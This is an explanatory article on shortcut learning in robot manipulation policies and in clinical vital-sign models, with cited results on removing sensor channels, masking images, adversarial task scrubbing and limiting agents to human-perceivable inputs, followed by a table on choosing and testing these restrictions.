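Suppose a policy must output +1 to move right or −1 to move left. In the demonstrations, a joint reading of +1 or −1 always has the same sign as the correct answer, and so does a faint visual signal of +0.1 or −0.1. The policy outputs a weighted sum of the two signals. Both weights start at zero, and training changes each in proportion to the error times the size of its signal, so the weight on the joint reading grows ten times as fast. The error disappears when the weights reach about 0.99 and 0.099. The visual signal then contributes 0.099 × 0.1, or about 1% of the answer. If someone later moves the object so that the two signals disagree, the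 policy will follow the joint reading.

In *When would Vision-Proprioception Policies Fail in Robotic Manipulation?*, Lu, Xia and colleagues (2026) tested robot policies trained to imitate demonstrations. Across eight simulated tasks, policies that received only camera images succeeded 73% of the time on average, compared with 63% for policies that also received the gripper's position, angle and opening. To find out when the extra information did harm, the researchers had a camera-only policy assemble two parts, but gave control to a policy with both kinds of input for ten time steps. The switch hardly mattered while the arm was moving steadily, but it noticeably reduced success when the arm had to locate its next target, which is when a policy most needs vision.

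The way researchers assemble robot data makes easy cues common. Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, point out that large collections combine recordings from many laboratories, each with its own few tasks and camera angles. For two laboratories with no tasks or angles in common, they measure how strongly angle and task are linked as

4 / (4 + D)

where D is the total variety of tasks and angles within the two laboratories, measured in bits. If each laboratory films one task from one angle, D is 0 and the result is 1, so the angle identifies the task perfectly. With four equally common tasks and four equally common angles in each laboratory, D is 8 and the result is 1/3. The angle still reveals which laboratory's tasks to expect, however. Removing that clue requires overlap, with the same tasks filmed from the same angles in both places.

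In one test, Xing and colleagues trained a robot policy on one instruction from one viewpoint and a second instruction from a second viewpoint. When they gave it the second instruction from the first viewpoint, it carried out the first instruction.

### Removing a sensor channel

*Do You Need Proprioceptive States in Visuomotor Policies?* (Zhao, Lu and colleagues, 2025) describes robots trained without any readings of the arm's own position. One task was to put a pen in a holder. All 300 demonstrations used a table 80 cm high, and the researchers then changed the height.

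| Successes in 30 trials | 80 cm | 72 cm | 90 cm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cameras and arm position | 30 | 0 | 0 |
| Cameras and arm position, corrected for table height | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Cameras only | 30 | 30 | 17 |
| Cameras only, with two wide-angle wrist cameras | 30 | 30 | 29 |

At the original height, the four policies performed the same. The clearest evidence of what went wrong is in the second row, where shifting the position readings by the change in table height alone restored perfect performance. The policy had evidently tied its movements to absolute positions instead of to the pen and the holder.

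Removing the position readings raised average success across several tasks from 0% to 85% at new heights, and from 6% to 64% when Zhao and colleagues moved objects or arms sideways. This worked only when the policy had a good view and issued commands as movements relative to the hand's current position. With every other command format tested, the policy failed completely at new heights and positions. With only an overhead camera, success on the pen task at new heights was 22%, compared with 98% when the two wide-angle wrist cameras were added.

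Once those wrist cameras were in place, removing the overhead camera helped further. With the pen holder 20 cm from its usual place, success rose from 0% to 80%. Zhao and colleagues explain that a wrist camera moves with the hand, so it records much the same picture wherever the table is, while the overhead view changes. They also report that a robot relying on vision alone may need more training when moved to a new background.

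Removing an input or output is safest when the task does not need it. *How to Better Train VLAs* (2026) describes a robotics competition in which two teams deleted the inputs and outputs of an unused arm. That arm had hardly moved in the demonstrations, so a slight displacement produced readings the policy had rarely seen. One team found that this could disrupt the working arm too, and sometimes made the robot collapse.

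On other tasks, agents can do better with the withheld input if they are trained to use it well. Lu and colleagues' camera-only policies succeeded in 44% of attempts at a threading task and 63% of attempts at pushing an object to a partly hidden target. Adding the gripper readings with ordinary training made both results worse. But when the researchers reduced how much training adjusted the part of the network that handles those readings, at moments when the arm's motion was changing, success rose to 53% and 74%.

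*ACiT* (2026) notes that when a robot misses a grasp, its gripper closes completely and its arm does not carry the expected load, while the camera still shows the object nearby. In one recorded trial, a policy that prioritized joint readings backed off and tried again. In the trials the researchers inspected, the policies compared with it kept searching in place. Sarusi's robot gripped a cup about twice as hard without force input as with it.

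Developers can sometimes change how they express a sensor reading instead of removing it. In *When Absolute State Fails*, Alvarez, Watanabe and colleagues (2026) trained a rail-mounted robot to pick up fallen bottles from store shelves and stand them upright. A policy that received the robot's exact position on the rails succeeded in 2.5% of trials overall, and its movements from new positions were so dangerous that the researchers stopped that part of the test. A policy without the rail position succeeded in 20%, and one that received only the robot's displacement since the start of the trial succeeded in 37.5%. Adding displacement helped mainly at familiar positions, where it raised success from 20% to 50%, compared with 20% to 25% at new ones. The policies also issued their commands in different formats, so the inputs may not explain the whole difference.

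### Hiding the wrist camera while the gripper is closed

An input that an agent needs at one stage of a task can mislead it at the next. A wrist camera helps a robot line up its gripper with an object, but once the robot is holding the object, the close-up view mostly shows which object it is. If the bowl always went on the plate in training, seeing the bowl can lead the robot to put it there even when the instruction says to put it on the stove.

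In *AC-VLA*, Peng, Peng and colleagues (2026) trained a vision-language-action model, a robot policy that takes camera images and a written instruction, and hid the wrist camera's view whenever the robot was carrying something to its destination. In simulation, masking alone raised success on two sets of tasks that paired familiar actions in new ways, from 35.5% to 47.3% on one set and from 46.6% to 67.0% on the other. Success on familiar tasks fell from 97.4% to 96.5%. On a real robot, success on new combinations rose from 35% to 82.5%, but that test also included training on separate parts of each task, so the gain can't be attributed to masking alone.

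Removing the wrist camera from a trained policy reduced its success on familiar tasks to below 3%. Peng and colleagues treat this as evidence of a shortcut, but it is weak evidence because a policy that has always had the camera may fail without it, even if it was using the camera properly. Their method also restores the full wrist view after training, so nothing physically prevents the finished policy from using that view while carrying an object.

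*Policy-Induced Hand Priors in Humanoid Dual-Arm Manipulation* (Jung and Park, 2026) shows that it can be hard to decide which channel to remove. A simulated humanoid had to pick up an apple with the appropriate hand. Adding wrist cameras raised overall success from 61.5% to 76.8%, but for one starting pose, success fell from 85% to 60% and the rate of reaching with the wrong hand rose from 6% to 33%. Covering the right wrist camera made the robot use its right hand less often for apples on its left, but did not eliminate the problem.

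Jung and Park then changed the starting angles of two joints in the right arm. Wrong-hand attempts fell from 7 of 8 to 0 of 4, whereas changing two other joints left them at 9 of 9. The numbers are small, but applying the original two angles to a different starting pose raised wrong-hand attempts from 0 of 12 to 7 of 7. The arm's pose was therefore the cue. Deleting the joint readings might not hide it, because cameras can also capture the arm.

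More varied data helped instead. In an earlier dataset, the robot's starting pose depended on where the apple was. Using eight starting poses rather than two, and pairing each with apples on both sides, raised the average success rate over six test poses from 14% to 73% for the policy with wrist cameras.

### Masking part of an image

Masking suits cues that occupy a known place, such as clutter on a table, but what counts as irrelevant can change during a task. *HSC-VLA* (2026) tested masks on a robot collecting several bowls. The robot succeeded 40% of the time without a mask and 10% with a fixed mask, which went out of date as the bowls moved and could hide things the robot now needed. Updating the mask after each step raised success to 72%.

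A background that looks irrelevant can also help an agent. *VLA-Trace* (2026) found that masking the background lowered average success for every model it tested, and concluded that the policies used the layout of the scene. That layout might be a shortcut or a sensible guide to where objects are. The policies may also have done worse because the masked images looked unfamiliar.

*See like a Robot* (2026) compared masks of equal size to test whether masking reduces success because the agent depends on what is hidden or because any mask disrupts it. Hiding the robot and the target object reduced success more than hiding an irrelevant area or the same number of scattered pixels. Success was about 52% with the latter two masks, which served as controls and were needed to distinguish the two explanations.

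Many systems use a second network to create the mask. According to *Sparse Masked Attention Policies for Reliable Generalization* (2026), these networks often generalize poorly because the mask depends on the whole image. A new background could therefore change which parts of the object the policy receives, even if the mask hides the background.

Some methods draw masks without hiding anything. *RoboMP-DINOv2* (2026) uses them to mark important regions while leaving every pixel available. *Artificial Foveated Perception for Mitigating Shortcut Learning in Robotic Foundation Models* (Sun, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) uses them only in training, to reward a policy for directing its attention (the weight it gives to each part of the image) toward the robot and relevant objects. On five real tasks with distractions such as stray socks, average success rose from 27% to 53%, and in familiar scenes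 it rose from 60% to 69%. Both methods train a policy to ignore the rest of the image but still let it receive the whole image, so a supervisor cannot rely on them to restrict what the policy senses.

Sun and colleagues also report that attention in simulated scenes with unfamiliar objects came to match human-drawn masks almost perfectly. This result is less persuasive than the success rates because training rewarded exactly that match.

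### Training a policy to ignore a cue

In *When Listening Becomes Easier* (Gerigk, Aspuru-Takata and colleagues, 2026), robots learned two tasks, each filmed from its own angle. The policies could therefore choose the right task from the camera angle and disregard the instruction. The researchers' remedy, task scrubbing, adds a second learner during training:

1. A classifier tries to work out from the policy's image features which task the robot is doing.
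2. Training improves the classifier, but also adjusts the image features to make its job harder.
3. At the same time, the policy learns to imitate the demonstrated actions.

The image features keep changing, so they become an unreliable guide to the task, while the instruction stays reliable. Gerigk and colleagues tested policies by pairing each instruction with the other task's camera angle. The table shows averages over three training runs for three widely used vision-language-action models.

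| Before → after scrubbing | Success on swapped pairs | Did the task that matched the camera angle | Success on familiar pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0 | 0% → 48% | 99% → 0% | 70% → 69% |
| SmolVLA | 10% → 73% | 0% → 0% | 62% → 74% |
| π0.5 | 0% → 28% | 100% → 28% | 66% → 45% |

Scrubbing worked in two of the three π0.5 training runs, but in the third the policy still followed the camera angle about 90% of the time, a difference hidden by the average. A developer who trained only one network could have concluded either that scrubbing works or that it doesn't. Failures alone are a poor measure of shortcuts, since SmolVLA usually failed on the swapped pairs before scrubbing but never followed the camera angle.

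On a real robot, cup color and a blue towel in the background indicated the task. Before scrubbing, one model followed these cues in every trial in which they were swapped. It never followed them after scrubbing and succeeded in every trial. The researchers trained only one network for each condition.

Scrubbing did not erase the cue. The classifier did no better than chance by the end of training, but a new classifier trained on the finished network could still identify the task from its image features. By itself, the first result would have suggested that the information was gone, and the second that scrubbing had failed. The swapped trials showed that the information remained but no longer controlled most of the policies. Measures of attention were also misleading. π0 still followed the camera angle in 68% of swapped trials when it was penalized for attending to images instead of scrubbed.

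Unlike the other restrictions, scrubbing doesn't require anyone to identify the cue, which is an important advantage when people cannot perceive it. The classifier searches for anything in the image that gives away the task, so scrubbing can also remove information that legitimately shows the robot what to do. Developers also have to choose how strongly to scrub. Gerigk and colleagues chose partly by performance on the swapped pairs, and they had no reliable way to choose without that test, which requires knowing what to swap.

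### Giving an agent only what people can perceive

The most thorough restriction would limit an agent to the information its supervisor has. DeepMind moved in this direction with AlphaStar, an agent that played the strategy game StarCraft II, though the aim was fair competition, not oversight. In matches that DeepMind announced in January 2019, AlphaStar beat two professional players 5–0 each. It could read the details of every visible unit on the map at once, while its opponents had to move a camera to see one area at a time.

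DeepMind then trained a version of AlphaStar that had to move a camera itself. A prototype lost a game to one of the same professionals, but it had trained for only seven days, so the loss is weak evidence of how much the restriction hurt its play. In DeepMind's internal ratings, the camera version was almost as strong as one that saw the whole map. Later in 2019, a version with a camera-like view and limits on how fast it could act ranked above 99.8% of active players.

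A camera lets a spectator see which part of the map the agent is examining, but not which details there affect its next move. Even with the camera, AlphaStar received the units' properties as lists of numbers instead of a picture.

Even inputs that people read every day can carry a cue they cannot perceive. *Bias in vital signs?* (Velichkovska, Gjoreski and colleagues, 2025) tested whether heart rate, breathing rate, blood pressure and blood oxygen could predict the recorded race of intensive-care patients. It compared 844 Black and 844 White patients, matched on age, sex, diagnosis and severity of illness. A model that combines many decision trees reached an AUC of 0.74, and 0.78 when ages were matched exactly instead of within five years.

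No single reading is enough to identify a patient's race. The median heart rate was 87 for Black patients and 84 for White patients, and median oxygen saturation from a fingertip sensor was 99% and 98%. But small differences add up, as they did across the 1,024 pixels of the invented scan. Ten independent, normally distributed measurements with an AUC of only 0.57 each would together reach about 0.71, and a doctor could read every number correctly without noticing the pattern.

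Part of the cue came from the equipment, because skin color affects fingertip oxygen sensors. A model using those readings with heart and breathing rates reached an AUC of 0.72, compared with 0.60 when the oxygen readings came from blood samples or arterial lines. When Velichkovska and colleagues used only invasive measurements, the model still reached 0.64. They could not isolate the remaining source, but the choice of which patients receive an arterial line might contribute.

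Much of the cue may be a simple sum. Logistic regression, which only adds up weighted inputs, reached 0.73 without the blood pressure readings, about the same as the more complex model. Its score of just 0.61 on the full set therefore does not establish that the more complex model found an intricate combination.

The study shows that replacing pixels with readable numbers would not prevent a model from using race. It does not show that a model trained to predict something else, such as sepsis, would do so, because the models in the study were trained to predict race. Developers cannot reasonably delete the vital signs, because intensive care depends on them. Filtering them may not be enough either, as models could still predict race from heavily filtered chest X-rays.

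### Choosing a restriction and testing it

| Restriction | When it suits | How to test it |
|---|---|---|
| Remove a channel | The task does not need it, or other inputs supply what is needed | Retrain without it, then vary what it measured, such as table height |
| Mask part of an input | The unwanted cue stays in a known place | Change what is behind the mask, and compare with masks of equal size elsewhere |
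| Train the model to ignore a feature | The cue is mixed with information the task needs, or nobody can locate it | Pair the cue with the wrong answer and count how often the model follows it |

Each test breaks a correlation that held in the training data. All four pen-placing policies scored 30 out of 30 at the usual table height because ordinary tests preserve that correlation. Developers should also check familiar tasks, since π0.5's success rate on them fell by about a third after scrubbing.

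When developers remove an input channel or mask an area, they should retrain the policy before judging the result, so that the altered input is no longer unfamiliar. Retraining may also lead the policy to rely on a substitute cue. This happened when researchers blocked one of the cues used by the networks that predicted diet from knee X-rays, so tests should also look for other shortcuts.

Testing a model trained to ignore a cue requires more trials and several training runs, because the model could still use the cue occasionally. Even if it never follows the cue in 40 trials, it could still do so up to about 7% of the time.

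If nobody knows which cue to swap, developers can test the agent in rooms or hospitals, or on robots, that were not used in its training. A good result is reassuring only about correlations that differed between the old and new settings. For example, a race prediction model that relied on fingertip oxygen sensors might work just as well at any other hospital that used the same sensors.
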